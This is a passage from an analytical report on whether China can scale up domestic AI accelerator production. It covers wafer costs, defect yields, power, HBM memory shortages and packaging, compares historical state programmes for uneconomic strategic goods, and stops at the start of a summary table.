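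SMIC therefore either makes far fewer than 50,000 advanced wafers a month or sells them well below the reported price. A low price would be a hidden subsidy to Huawei, paid for by SMIC's shareholders and other customers. Sales through companies that SMIC does not consolidate could also explain part of the difference.

### The subsidy per chip

Each Ascend 950 needs two working logic dies. The table shows the wafer cost per working pair at three defect densities, before packaging losses.

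| Cost of one wafer | D = 0.14 (41 pairs) | D = 0.25 (26 pairs) | D = 0.5 (10 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $245 | $380 | $1,030 |
| $20,000 | $490 | $760 | $2,070 |
| $200,000 | $4,900 | $7,600 | $20,700 |

If only 80% of packages work, each figure rises by a quarter.

For comparison, $20,000 is a reasonable price to assume for an Ascend processor. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, puts the older 910B at about $16,000, and its figure for the 910C's computing power per dollar implies a price of about $26,000. If a wafer also cost $20,000 and had few defects, the logic dies would make up about 2.5% of the processor's price. If the wafer cost ten times as much, they would make up about a quarter.

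The subsidy needed to compete with a normal producer is smaller still. At $10,000 per wafer and 0.07 defects per cm², TSMC could make the same pair of dies for about $185. A Chinese fab whose wafers cost $20,000 would spend roughly $300 more per chip at 0.14 defects per cm², and $1,900 more at 0.5. The support required per accelerator is therefore modest. Blablová and Rahman say that SMIC's low yields make its chips much less economically viable and that state support has to ease the burden, which is true for a company with thin margins.

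Low yield becomes a serious financial problem only when wafers are also very expensive. At $200,000 per wafer and 0.5 defects per cm², the logic dies alone would cost more than the assumed price of the finished processor. At $20,000 per wafer, that would happen only if each wafer provided a single working pair of logic dies, a die yield of 1.4%. At that yield, the state would run out of wafers and scanner time long before it ran out of money.

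A wafer cost of $20,000 is also high enough to include the cost of the fab. A fab that makes 10,000 wafers a month produces 600,000 in five years. Spreading a capital cost of $3 billion to $6 billion over them adds $5,000 to $10,000 to each wafer. If a servicing ban or a better process made the fab useless after two years, the capital cost would rise to $12,500 to $25,000 per wafer. That would be ruinous for a commercial chipmaker, but it would add less than $1,000 to the cost of each processor if the wafers had few defects.

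A state could also afford the wafers for a frontier-scale supply. Making one million H100-equivalents a year would take 5,100 to 21,500 wafers a month, which at $20,000 each would cost $1.2 billion to $5.2 billion a year. SMIC's revenue in 2025 was $9.3 billion, according to The Standard's *SMIC's profit surges 39pc last year, sees above-average sales growth for 2026*. Memory, packaging and servers would cost more than the logic wafers, but a buyer needs those whether or not the fab has EUV.

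### Electricity for the fab

TSMC uses about 2,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity for each 300 mm wafer it ships, averaged over all its products. If a multipatterned wafer takes 3,000 kWh, a fab that processes 10,000 a month would draw about 41 megawatts (MW) on average. Processing 100,000 a month would take about 410 MW, less than half of what the largest AI data centres draw.

A fab without EUV may not use much more electricity than one with it. An EUV scanner draws more than a megawatt, several times as much as an immersion scanner, because most of its light never reaches the wafer. Not running EUV scanners offsets part of the electricity used by the additional etching, deposition and cleaning machines.

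Low yields matter more, because the fab uses as much electricity on dies that fail as on dies that work. At 3,000 kWh per wafer, making one million H100-equivalents a year would take 21 MW at 0.14 defects per cm² and 88 MW at 0.5. Running the finished chips would take thousands of megawatts.

### Electricity for the chips

Blablová and Rahman list the power draw of both the Ascend 910C and the H100 as 700 watts. The 910C's peak speed is 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second, against 989 trillion for the H100, so it uses about 1.3 times as much energy per operation. Nvidia's B200, the H100's successor, reaches 2,250 trillion at 1,000 watts, so the 910C uses about 2.1 times as much energy per operation as the B200.

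Comparing theoretical peak performance does not seem to overstate Huawei's 910C relative to the H100. In tests by DeepSeek, the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance. Blablová and Rahman calculate that this is roughly 80% of the 910C's theoretical peak, while the H100 reaches about 70% to 75% of its peak on large matrix multiplications. These results are for single chips, and the 910C may do worse in a large cluster.

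Complete systems also need electricity for processors, switches and optical links. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which connects 384 of the 910C chips, draws about 559 kilowatts (kW). It put Nvidia's NVL72, a cabinet of 72 Blackwell chips, at about 145 kW. CloudMatrix has more total computing power but uses 2.3 times as much electricity per unit of it.

Nvidia's efficiency has since improved faster than Huawei's. A cabinet of its 2026 generation, Vera Rubin, performs about 1.2 million trillion 8-bit operations per second and draws an estimated 200 kW. For the Ascend 950, the table uses an assumed 1.0 to 1.5 kW per chip, including its share of the network; the upper figure is CloudMatrix's power draw per chip. The last column adds 25% for cooling and electrical losses.

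| System | H100-equivalents | Power draw (kW) | kW per H100-equivalent | Gigawatts per million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 (Ascend 910C) | 303 | 559 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 182 | 145 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Ascend 950, per chip | 0.5 | 1.0 to 1.5 | 2.0 to 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.7 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Vera Rubin) | about 610 | about 200 | 0.33 | 0.4 |

The Blackwell figure is close to what operators achieve. Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 2 work out to 0.7 to 0.9 gigawatts (GW) per million H100-equivalents. The Vera Rubin figure applies only to 8-bit arithmetic, where Nvidia made its largest gains. Vera Rubin's advantage is smaller in 16-bit work.

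One million H100-equivalents therefore needed about 1.3 GW more power in CloudMatrix systems than in Blackwell systems. With the 2026 systems, the difference grows to 2.1–3.3 GW, roughly the output of two or three large nuclear reactors.

China has recently added more than 400 GW of generating capacity a year. Most of it is wind and solar, which on average produce far less than their rated maximum, so energy is a fairer comparison than capacity. Running enough Ascend 950s to match one million H100s would take 22 to 33 terawatt-hours (TWh) if they ran all year. China uses about 10,000 TWh a year, and its consumption has been growing by around 500 TWh annually. The chips would use 4% to 7% of one year's growth.

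Electricity would be a bigger obstacle to matching American supply. Matching Nvidia's expected 2026 output of 23 million H100-equivalents with Ascend 950s would require 57 to 85 GW. That is 500 to 750 TWh a year, as much as China adds in 12 to 18 months. Even China would then have to divert electricity from other users or expand its supply considerably faster.

A data centre needs power at one site at all hours, while much of the new wind and solar capacity is in the north and west and depends on the weather. Planners can put data centres near the supply, for example in Inner Mongolia, which has plenty of wind and solar capacity and where Huawei has its Horinger site. They still have to build substations, storage and lines, and keep coal plants available for windless nights.

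Over its life, a chip's electricity probably costs more than its logic dies. An Ascend 950 and its cooling would draw 1.25 to 1.9 kW. At 8 cents per kWh, that costs about $900 to $1,300 a year, or $3,500 to $5,300 over four years. The logic dies cost $490 to $2,070 at $20,000 per wafer. A state that wants companies to use domestic chips may therefore have to subsidise their power bills as well as the fab. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were already offering to cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips.

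### Building the fab and learning to use it

TSMC took a little over two years to get its 5 nm fab in Tainan from groundbreaking in January 2018 to volume production in the second quarter of 2020. Its first fab in Arizona took more than three and a half years, from April 2021 to late 2024. China is likely to be closer to the Taiwanese pace, since it has experienced builders and officials who can approve projects quickly. At that pace, a fab approved in December 2026 would start production in early 2029, so any capacity meant to meet the early 2028 target must already be under construction.

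The state can save some time by putting up buildings before it knows which machines will arrive. SMIC's problem in 2026 was that it had bought key machines without all the supporting equipment. A missing etcher or inspection tool can stop an entire production line, and paying more for it does not help if the supplier needs an export licence. SMIC lists late deliveries and a shortage of qualified suppliers among its main risks, along with parts, software and service. It also said in August that it would speed up qualification, the testing that newly added capacity must pass before customers accept its wafers.

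Building machines at home takes longer than buying them. Tom's Hardware points out that ASML had mature immersion scanners for 28 nm chips around 2010 and commercial support for 5 nm-class multipatterning in 2020. ASML had money and access to the world's best suppliers throughout that decade. A Chinese company can copy some of ASML's solutions, but it has to find or create replacements for many of those suppliers.

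Engineers are scarce too. SMIC says that running a fab involves thousands of processes and dozens of disciplines, and that the growing number of Chinese chip companies has led to a large shortage of skilled people. SMIC's shipments rose by 15% in the year to the first half of 2026, while its workforce grew by about 7%. It had 2,420 research and development staff, 130 more than a year earlier, and 40% of them were under 30.

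Doubling the salaries of SMIC's entire research staff would cost about $170 million a year, less than the price of three immersion scanners. But if SMIC used the money to hire experienced engineers from Hua Hong or a memory maker, China would have no more of them than before. Universities can produce more graduates within a few years, but they then need time in a working fab. Foreign experts can shorten the process, and Chinese companies have recruited many from Taiwan and South Korea.

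Several Chinese projects with large budgets have achieved little without such people and reliable management. Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) started in 2017 with local government backing, a plan for 14 nm and 7 nm chips and a promised investment of about $20 billion. It hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, as chief executive. In late 2019 it received an ASML scanner, which it soon pledged to a bank as security for a loan. The project ran short of money in 2020, and the local government took it over. In early 2021 HSMC dismissed its staff without having produced a chip.

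A fab in Chengdu failed at a later stage of construction. In 2017, the American company GlobalFoundries and the city agreed on a project worth about $10 billion. They put up the building but never equipped it for volume production, and GlobalFoundries closed the operation in 2020.

A rich state can afford such losses, and HSMC never spent most of the money it had announced. The bigger worry is that the scanner stood idle and engineers spent years on a fab that never opened, because money cannot easily replace the machine or their time. Local governments compete to attract chip companies, so more subsidies can spread the country's few experienced teams over too many sites. Beijing can reduce this risk by giving most of the money to companies that already make advanced chips, but then it depends heavily on SMIC.

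Even a well-run fab needs time to improve its yield. A wafer spends about three months in production, so engineers who change an early step may wait nearly that long to see how the finished chips perform. That allows about eight complete rounds of changes in two years. To learn faster, engineers can test many changes in parallel, move experimental wafers to the front of the queue and measure test structures during production. These methods reduce output, which a subsidised fab can accept, and they work best with inspection tools that China finds hard to buy. A new fab can also start from SMIC's recipes, as Hua Hong is doing, and avoid many early mistakes. But a fab that opened in 2028 would probably still be improving its yield on large AI dies in 2030.

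## Memory and packaging as limits on AI chip output

With Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone, Huawei could equip only about 240,000 AI processors in 2026. The logic dies for those processors would take fewer than 1,000 wafers a month unless SMIC's yields are very poor. Even by the lowest estimate, China starts roughly 20,000 advanced wafers a month, so memory limits output long before lithography does. Slower memory and leaner designs make up part of the shortfall, more for running models than for training them.

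### Why a processor needs fast memory

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which the processor has to read from memory before calculating with them. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the processor reads the weights again for each token. If each weight takes up one byte, the processor performs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every byte it reads.

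Each second, Huawei's Ascend 950DT can read 4 trillion bytes from memory and perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations, or 250 operations for each byte read. When it generates text for a single user, more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity goes unused. The chip can serve many users each time it reads the weights, but it would have to generate about 125 replies at once to use all of that capacity, and each reply needs its own memory.

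The amount of memory matters as well as its speed. A model with a trillion one-byte weights needs seven chips with 144 GB of memory each just to hold its weights. Extra logic dies are of little use without memory to package with them.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimated how many Ascend chips each source of memory could support in 2026 and added up the results. The last column converts Epoch's chip counts into computing power.

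| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Epoch AI's total is consistent with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends. This is only limited confirmation, because half of the total is Huawei's own reported plan for the 950PR. Epoch AI also calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

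Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM starts from the number of wafers that CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM (ordinary working memory), devotes to HBM. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, a SemiAnalysis report (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), puts this at 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 30,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. This delay and the gradual increase in wafers during the year cut its 2026 estimate to a quarter of what 30,000 wafers a month would support. It assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all the output of a smaller company, XMC, which it assumes makes a tenth as much.

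Low yields reduce the output further. Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of CXMT's HBM dies work and that 70% of the stacks survive assembly, for a combined yield of about 25%. If a wafer holds 500 memory dies, about 175 of them work, enough for almost 22 stacks of eight, and about 15 of those stacks survive. A 950DT with 96 GB uses four stacks, so after the usual 20% packaging loss one memory wafer supports three chips. A logic wafer with 0.14 defects per cm² supports about 33, so it needs about eleven memory wafers. At a combined yield of 70%, it would need about four.

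Recent reports suggest even 240,000 is too high. In October 2026, Reuters' sources said CXMT would begin limited production of HBM3E, a more advanced generation, within two months. They put its yield at 20% to 30%, against about 70% at the South Korean market leader SK hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume, and that nobody had confirmed production on XMC's HBM line. Huawei would need about 1.2 million working stacks for 240,000 chips. CXMT may be supplying more than is publicly known, since Huawei does not say who makes its HBM.

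A year earlier, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reached a similar number. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of the older 910C chips. But the two estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI takes its wafer numbers from SemiAnalysis. In *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026), Borecraft estimates that CXMT is moving about 60,000 wafers a month to HBM, twice SemiAnalysis's figure.

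### Logic wafers without memory

Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to devote 55,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. The 2028 figure would be a fifth of CXMT's total capacity, which they expect to reach 500,000 wafers a month. Morgan Stanley gives the same figure for total capacity, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026).

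From these figures, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 on domestic HBM, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. That is fewer than the 1.4 million projected for the Colossus 2 data centre in 2026. The calculation assumes that Huawei will get only 65% of CXMT's HBM by 2028, because rivals such as Cambricon and Alibaba are increasing their own production.

The table shows how many logic wafers a month Huawei would need for this output, at the same three defect densities as before.

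| Huawei's output on Chinese memory | D = 0.14 | D = 0.25 | D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, HBM only (120,000 H100-equivalents) | 600 | 950 | 2,600 |
| 2026, with the 950PR (500,000) | 2,500 | 3,900 | 10,700 |
| 2028, HBM only (1 million) | 5,100 | 7,900 | 21,500 |

If China reaches its reported target of 100,000 advanced wafers a month by 2028, it will have no HBM for most of them. Rival designers' share of CXMT's memory would be enough for about half as many logic wafers as Huawei's share, and 50 million phone chips would take another 11,300 to 18,700 wafers. That would leave 50,000 to 81,000 wafers a month that fabs could use only for other products or for AI chips with slower memory. For 2026, Patel and colleagues calculate that China's logic capacity could support more than 5 million 910Cs, about 17 times as many as its HBM could.

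Memory may stop being the main limit by 2030. In an optimistic scenario, Epoch AI assumes that China then starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. It also assumes a chip with twice as much computing power per gigabyte as the 96 GB 950DT. Under these assumptions, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. At the 950's computing power per wafer, the logic dies would take 61,000 to 92,000 wafers a month even with few defects, so fab capacity could limit output again.

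### Slower memory for reading prompts

Huawei has already found a partial substitute for HBM. Its 950PR has the same logic dies as the 950DT but reads memory at only 1.6 trillion bytes a second. Epoch AI thinks the memory is close to LPDDR, the type used in phones, because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM. Tom's Hardware lists a card built on the 950PR with 112 GB of HBM. Epoch AI's explanation fits the supply better, since 750,000 chips would need far more Chinese HBM than anyone reports.

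CXMT can easily make this memory. Wang and colleagues write that a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. On that basis, the memory for 750,000 950PRs would take at most about 9,000 wafers a month, or 3% of CXMT's output.

The loss of performance depends on the task. A model first processes the prompt, a stage called prefill. It can process many tokens at once, so each reading of the weights supports many operations and slow memory reduces speed only a little. Writing the reply, called decode, depends mostly on memory speed, and the 950PR decodes at about 40% of the 950DT's speed.

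An operator can therefore use 950PRs to read prompts and 950DTs to write replies. Suppose a service runs on 167 950DTs, which spend 40% of their time on prompts and 60% on replies. The operator could replace 67 of them with 950PRs to handle the prompts, and the remaining 100 could write as many replies as before. The 950PRs would also have to send the processed prompts to the 950DTs over the network, which takes some time.

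If Huawei uses 950PRs to process prompts and its other chips to generate replies, it will probably have more 950PRs than it can use this way. Even if all of its 950DTs and 910Cs generated replies, they would keep only about 500,000 of the 750,000 950PRs busy processing prompts. The rest would have to generate replies at 40% speed.

Slower memory makes a chip less useful for training. Patel and colleagues consider it unsuitable for leading language models that use modern reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by writing and scoring many answers. Huawei's chip names are consistent with this view, since the "DT" in its next chip, the 960DT, stands for decode and training, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Most of the 950PR's 380,000 H100-equivalents are therefore less useful for training than the same number of H100s.

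DeepSeek has chosen the faster version, the 950DT, even for running its models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Its 160,000 chips would be half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026.

The penalty will grow in the next generation. ServerNews gives the 960PR 2.4 trillion bytes a second, a quarter of the 960DT's 9.6 trillion.

### More computing power per gigabyte

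Huawei can also put less memory in each chip. It lists the 950DT with 144 GB or 96 GB, and both versions read memory at the same speed. The smaller version probably uses stacks of eight dies instead of twelve, so the same number of memory dies would equip 50% more chips. Total memory would stay the same, while total computing speed and memory reading speed would both rise by 50%. But the operator would have to spread each model across more chips, which would then spend more time communicating. Shorter stacks are also easier to make. If 70% of eight-die stacks survive assembly, a similar failure rate per layer would leave 59% of twelve-die stacks.

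A more radical design would put four logic dies beside the same four stacks. That would double the arithmetic for each gigabyte and use some of the spare logic wafers. It could speed up prefill and some training work considerably, but decode would hardly benefit because the chip would not read its memory any faster. Huawei has not moved in this direction. The 960DT has twice the computing power of the 950DT, but its 288 GB of memory is also twice that of the 144 GB version.

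The current balance between memory speed and arithmetic in Huawei's chips suits decode, the stage when a model generates its output, fairly well. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's 2028 output on domestic HBM would equal 2.8 million H100s in memory speed. A state that mainly wanted to run models would therefore get more from the same memory than a count of H100-equivalents based on arithmetic suggests.

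### Packaging

Packaging is one of China's strengths, and Chinese companies have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. JCET and Tongfu, two of the country's largest packaging companies, are building capacity to stack HBM. Export controls do not cover most of the machines that thin, cut, align and bond wafers, though they do cover some of the machines that make the vertical connections through a stack.

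The interposer, the slab of silicon that connects logic and memory, has much coarser wiring than a processor, so older machines can print it. If each interposer measures 1,800 mm², a wafer holds about 24. One million H100-equivalents a year would then require roughly 8,700 interposer wafers a month, less than 2% of SMIC's total capacity.

Packaging yield is a bigger concern than packaging capacity, because a failed package can waste good HBM. Raising the yield from 80% to 90% would add an eighth to output with the same memory. Larger packages make high yields harder to reach because they have more parts that can fail.

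Huawei is also designing its own HBM, made by joining five whole wafers directly, copper to copper. unwire.hk's *華為將發表客製化 HBM 論文 數據接腳是 HBM4 標準兩倍* (2026) reports that it has twice as many data connections as the latest standard, but no production date or published yield. Bonding whole wafers can put good dies on top of bad ones. If 90% of the dies on each wafer worked, 59% of the stacks would have five working dies. At the 35% that Wang and colleagues assume for CXMT, almost none would, unless spare circuits could repair the bad dies.

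### What spending can achieve

CXMT has decided to make HBM3E at a 20% to 30% yield even though it would earn more from ordinary DRAM, on which its gross margin reached about 85% in the first half of 2026. Its third-quarter revenue works out to around $20,000 per wafer, so moving 100,000 wafers a month to HBM would cost it about $24 billion a year in revenue, less whatever the HBM earned. That is several times the cost of the logic wafers for 1 million H100-equivalents, but only slightly more than 0.1% of China's economic output. Wang and colleagues already include government pressure on CXMT in their forecast.

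The memory shortage has also pushed up chip prices. Huawei raised its price for the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than $37,000, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). That is nearly twice the $20,000 assumed earlier, so the cost of logic dies matters even less.

The state could go much further and convert half of CXMT's expected 350,000 wafers a month to HBM. At today's 25% yield, that would produce about 32 million stacks a year, enough for 6.4 million 950DTs. Those chips would equal 3.2 million H100s, more than two clusters the size of Colossus 2. Their logic dies would take about 17,000 wafers a month if few were defective. The supply of memory wafers is therefore not the main obstacle.

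Converting the production lines is the slow part. In September 2025 CXMT had not yet installed the equipment to do this on a large scale. Patel and colleagues think it can still buy from Japan the machines it needs for the vertical connections, and that older stacking machines would work more slowly at little extra cost. The state could make up for the lower speed by buying more of them. CXMT is also building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai for at least $2.5 billion that can handle about 30,000 units a month. If a unit is a wafer, the plant could handle all the HBM wafers that SemiAnalysis expects at the end of 2026. If it is a finished stack, the plant could supply enough for only about 72,000 950DTs a year.

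Money does less to stop dies from cracking, warping or overheating when a plant stacks them. Even the leading manufacturers struggle with these faults in twelve-die stacks. CXMT's engineers have to find the causes through repeated trials, and its HBM3E samples still perform more like the previous generation. The company has sent customers a revised design meant to improve the yield. Mass production could start in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

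## States that accepted uneconomic production of strategic goods

Several governments have made a strategic good at a heavy loss because they could not rely on buying it. The United States enriched uranium and synthesised rubber this way during the Second World War, Germany and South Africa made petrol from coal, and the Soviet Union built its own microchip industry. The uranium, fuel and rubber programmes all produced a usable substitute in quantity, while Soviet chips stayed years behind American ones. Four questions help to explain the difference and to decide which precedent fits AI chips:

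- Could money replace the missing input?
- Was the required quantity fixed, or did it grow?
- Was the product as good as the one it replaced?
- Did a rival keep improving?

### Uranium at Oak Ridge

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which is chemically identical and about 1% heavier. One way to separate them is to charge the atoms and send them through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones slightly more. In the larger American machines, called calutrons, the beams curved with a radius of about 1.2 m and the two isotopes landed about 1.5 cm apart. Each machine collected very little, so the wartime bomb project built 1,152 of them at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, according to the Nuclear Museum. Copper was too scarce for the magnet coils, so engineers wound them with 14,700 tons of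 silver from the US Treasury.

The plant cost far more than first estimated. Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects far exceeded* (2025), quoting what appears to be the memoir of General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic project, gives a first construction estimate of $12 million to $17 million, though for a much smaller plant. The Department of Energy's *Y-12 Electromagnetic Separation Plant* puts the final construction cost at $303 million and the total, including operation to the end of 1946, at almost $573 million. In December 1942 planners had expected the whole atomic project to cost about $400 million.

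Besides the calutron plant, Y-12, Groves built two plants that enriched uranium by other methods. K-25 pushed uranium gas through more than 3,000 stages of porous barriers, which let the lighter atoms through slightly faster. It cost $500 million, according to the Department of Energy. The other plant used differences in temperature and took 90 days to build, according to the department's historians. By March 1945 both were supplying partly enriched uranium to Y-12, which enriched it further to produce the uranium-235 for the Hiroshima bomb.

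After the war K-25 could make more enriched uranium than Y-12 at lower cost, as the National Park Service notes. By the end of 1946 the government had dismantled all but two of Y-12's 17 groups of calutrons, and more than 20,000 people had lost their jobs.

Enriching uranium for a bomb suited a state that could ignore cost. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kg of uranium, of which roughly 80% was uranium-235. Producing that much uranium-235 would take about 17 months at 100 grams a day, the first target planners set for Y-12. The amount needed did not rise while the plant was producing it, and uranium-235 from a calutron worked as well as uranium-235 from any other process. The same government also owned the better process that overtook the calutrons.

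### German fuel from coal

Germany had plenty of coal and very little oil. *Fueling the Third Reich* (Krammer, 1978) describes two processes that German chemists developed for turning coal into oil. In hydrogenation, a plant combines coal with hydrogen at 200 to 700 times atmospheric pressure and 400 to 600 °C. In the Fischer-Tropsch process, a plant uses steam to break coal down into carbon monoxide and hydrogen, then recombines these gases over a catalyst into synthetic crude oil.

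Imported fuel was several times cheaper than synthetic fuel made by hydrogenation. In 1934 the Nazi government guaranteed IG Farben, the chemical company that owned the hydrogenation process, prices and a market for ten years. By December 1936 it had also raised the import duty on petrol to about 27 pfennigs a kilogram. Heinrich Bütefisch, an IG Farben director, later told interrogators that making fuel by hydrogenation cost 24 to 25 pfennigs (British Intelligence Objectives Sub-Committee, *Synthetic Oil Production in Germany*, 1946). On those figures, the duty alone exceeded the cost of making synthetic fuel, so importers could not have competed on price.

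In 1936 Hermann Göring promised to make Germany independent of foreign fuel within 18 months. He planned to raise the output of synthetic and natural oil from 1.4 million tons to 4.3 million by 1940, partly by building ten new hydrogenation plants for 1.15 billion Reichsmarks. But steel, labour and private capital ran short. In 1938 the government cut its fuel targets by 15%, and production in 1940 still fell about 5% short of the reduced target.

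By Bütefisch's figures, the plants nevertheless made 3.8 million tons of fuel in 1943, nearly 90% of it by hydrogenation. *Germany's Synthetic Fuel Industry 1927-45* counts twelve hydrogenation and nine Fischer-Tropsch plants by the end of the war. Hydrogenation expanded much more because it produced good aviation petrol. Bütefisch said that Fischer-Tropsch petrol had an octane rating of only 40 to 45, too low for most engines, though the process made very good diesel.

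Germany's needs grew with its conquests. Its forces burned 268,000 tons of motor petrol in June 1941, when they invaded the Soviet Union. For comparison, the synthetic plants produced about 320,000 tons of all fuels a month on average in 1943. The government reduced civilian petrol consumption from about 200,000 tons a month at the start of the war to less than 25,000 in 1943. Even at the peak, synthetic fuel provided only 29% of the oil available to Germany, according to *German Developments in the Production of Synthetic Liquid Fuels*. Half of the total was crude oil from Romania and Hungary.

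The industry also relied on forced labour. By September 1944 it had 34,000 slave labourers, at least 30% of its workforce.

Allied bombers began to attack the synthetic plants in May 1944, and the German air force soon had a tenth of the minimum fuel it needed. Krammer blames the breakdown of transport more than damage to the plants, which lost only 13% of their capacity. But Bütefisch told his interrogators that bombing the plants had done far more harm than bombing the railways. Other historians credit Allied ground forces instead, a view Parramore discusses in *The Combined Bomber Offensive’s Destruction of Germany’s Refined-Fuels Industry*. On any of these accounts, Germany lacked the fuel it needed for the war even though it had solved the technical problem of making it.

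### South African fuel under embargo

South Africa adopted the Fischer-Tropsch process for similar reasons and used it for much longer. Sparks (2016), in *Between ‘Artificial Economics’ and the ‘Discipline of the Market’*, traces the history of Sasol, which the state founded in 1950. Its first plant opened in 1954 and had severe technical problems for the rest of the decade. The government supported Sasol with a levy on fuel, import tariffs and a rule that let it charge the same price as importers. Etienne Rousseau, its managing director, wrote that oil from coal required "artificial economics and Government protection". He also admitted that Sasol would have been in great trouble without a patient government.

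The journalist Terry Bell wrote in 2008 that fuel from coal cost close to $30 a barrel in the early years, when crude oil cost no more than $10. At that price, even Rousseau opposed expansion, and in 1960 he advised the government to buy cheap foreign oil and store it. South Africa built two much larger plants only after the 1973 oil shock and the Iranian revolution had made crude expensive and harder to obtain.

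The burden was very heavy at the time. The ANC's *Oil Fuels Apartheid* (1985), a joint statement by two liberation movements, put the cost of the plants at more than $10 billion and the continuing cost of the effort at almost $2 billion a year. The statement's debt figures imply that this annual cost was about 3.5% of the country's economic output. The ANC was campaigning for a stricter oil embargo and wanted to show that Sasol was failing, so its numbers may be high. The statement reported that South Africa still imported more than 60% of its oil and would have to spend another $16 billion to $20 billion by 1995 to reach 70% self-sufficiency. After that, the country would need a new plant every three years to keep up with demand.

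South Africa never became self-sufficient, but it came closer than the ANC expected. By 1997 it made 195,000 of the 450,000 barrels it used each day from coal and natural gas, according to *Synthetic fuels aiding South Africa to advance its world energy role* (Knott, 1997). Consultants hired by the government found that Sasol's fuel saved more than $1.1 billion a year in foreign currency, and they considered this benefit greater than the cost of the subsidies.

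Sasol kept operating after the embargo ended, but it still needed state support. IISD's *Understanding the Role of Subsidies in South Africa's Coal-Based Liquid Fuel Sector* estimates that support at 6.6 billion rand in 2019, most of it from an exemption from the carbon tax. Only one synthetic fuel plant still operates, according to Daily Investor's *Vital South African industry disappearing in front of everyone's eyes*.

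Sasol faced easier competition than a chipmaker does. Its petrol was similar enough to the oil companies' product that they could share supplies, and imported petrol did not improve each year. The 1973 rise in oil prices made Sasol more competitive without any improvement in its process.

### American synthetic rubber

Early in 1942 Japan conquered the parts of South-East Asia that supplied about 90% of American natural rubber. The United States used roughly 600,000 tons a year and had less than two years' supply in stock. The government spent about $700 million on about fifty plants to produce synthetic rubber, which rubber, oil and chemical companies ran for it. The companies shared their patents and used a common recipe to make butadiene and styrene into a rubber that German chemists had invented.

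At first the plants made most of their butadiene from grain alcohol. This cost much more than making it from petroleum, but the alcohol plants could start sooner. American synthetic rubber output rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. After the war, when speed mattered less, petroleum largely replaced alcohol. The government sold most of the plants to private companies in 1955.

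The synthetic rubber was good enough for car tyres, but large lorry tyres made from it overheated, so manufacturers mixed in natural rubber from the stockpile. The programme otherwise had nearly every advantage. The country had its own oil, grain and engineers, it knew roughly how much rubber it needed, and natural rubber was not improving.

### Soviet microelectronics

The Soviet Union had excellent physicists and a government willing to pay for chips. In the early 1960s it made Zelenograd, a new town near Moscow, the centre of its microelectronics industry. The ministry in charge increasingly told its engineers to copy American chips. The engineers opened a chip's package, photographed the circuits layer by layer and drew masks from the photographs.

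This method reveals a chip's design but very little about how to make it, because furnace temperatures, gas purity and etching times leave no clear trace in the finished circuit. Soviet factories also struggled with impure chemicals, dust and unreliable machines, so many of their chips failed. Western governments restricted exports of chipmaking equipment, and the machines that Soviet agents bought through front companies came without the maker's engineers or a steady supply of spare parts. No reliable figure exists for the extra cost, because planners set the prices.

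Soviet plants made chips in large numbers, including those in missiles, satellites and calculators. In the mid-1980s American intelligence estimated that the industry was about five years behind that of the United States. Keeping the lag that short took considerable skill, since American chips were improving quickly, but the gap in performance was still large. Memory chips quadrupled in capacity about every three years, so a chip five years out of date held about a tenth as much data. A factory would have had to make ten times as many working chips to provide the same total memory, and poor yields further increased the number of wafers needed.

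The lag hurt the armed forces less where their needs were fixed. A guidance computer that could steer a missile in 1975 could still do so in 1985. The lag did more harm in industry and science, where Western users kept finding uses for each faster generation of machines.

### Why the Soviet case turned out differently

| Programme | Could money replace the missing input? | Required quantity | Quality of the product | Competing product |
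|---|---|---|---|---|
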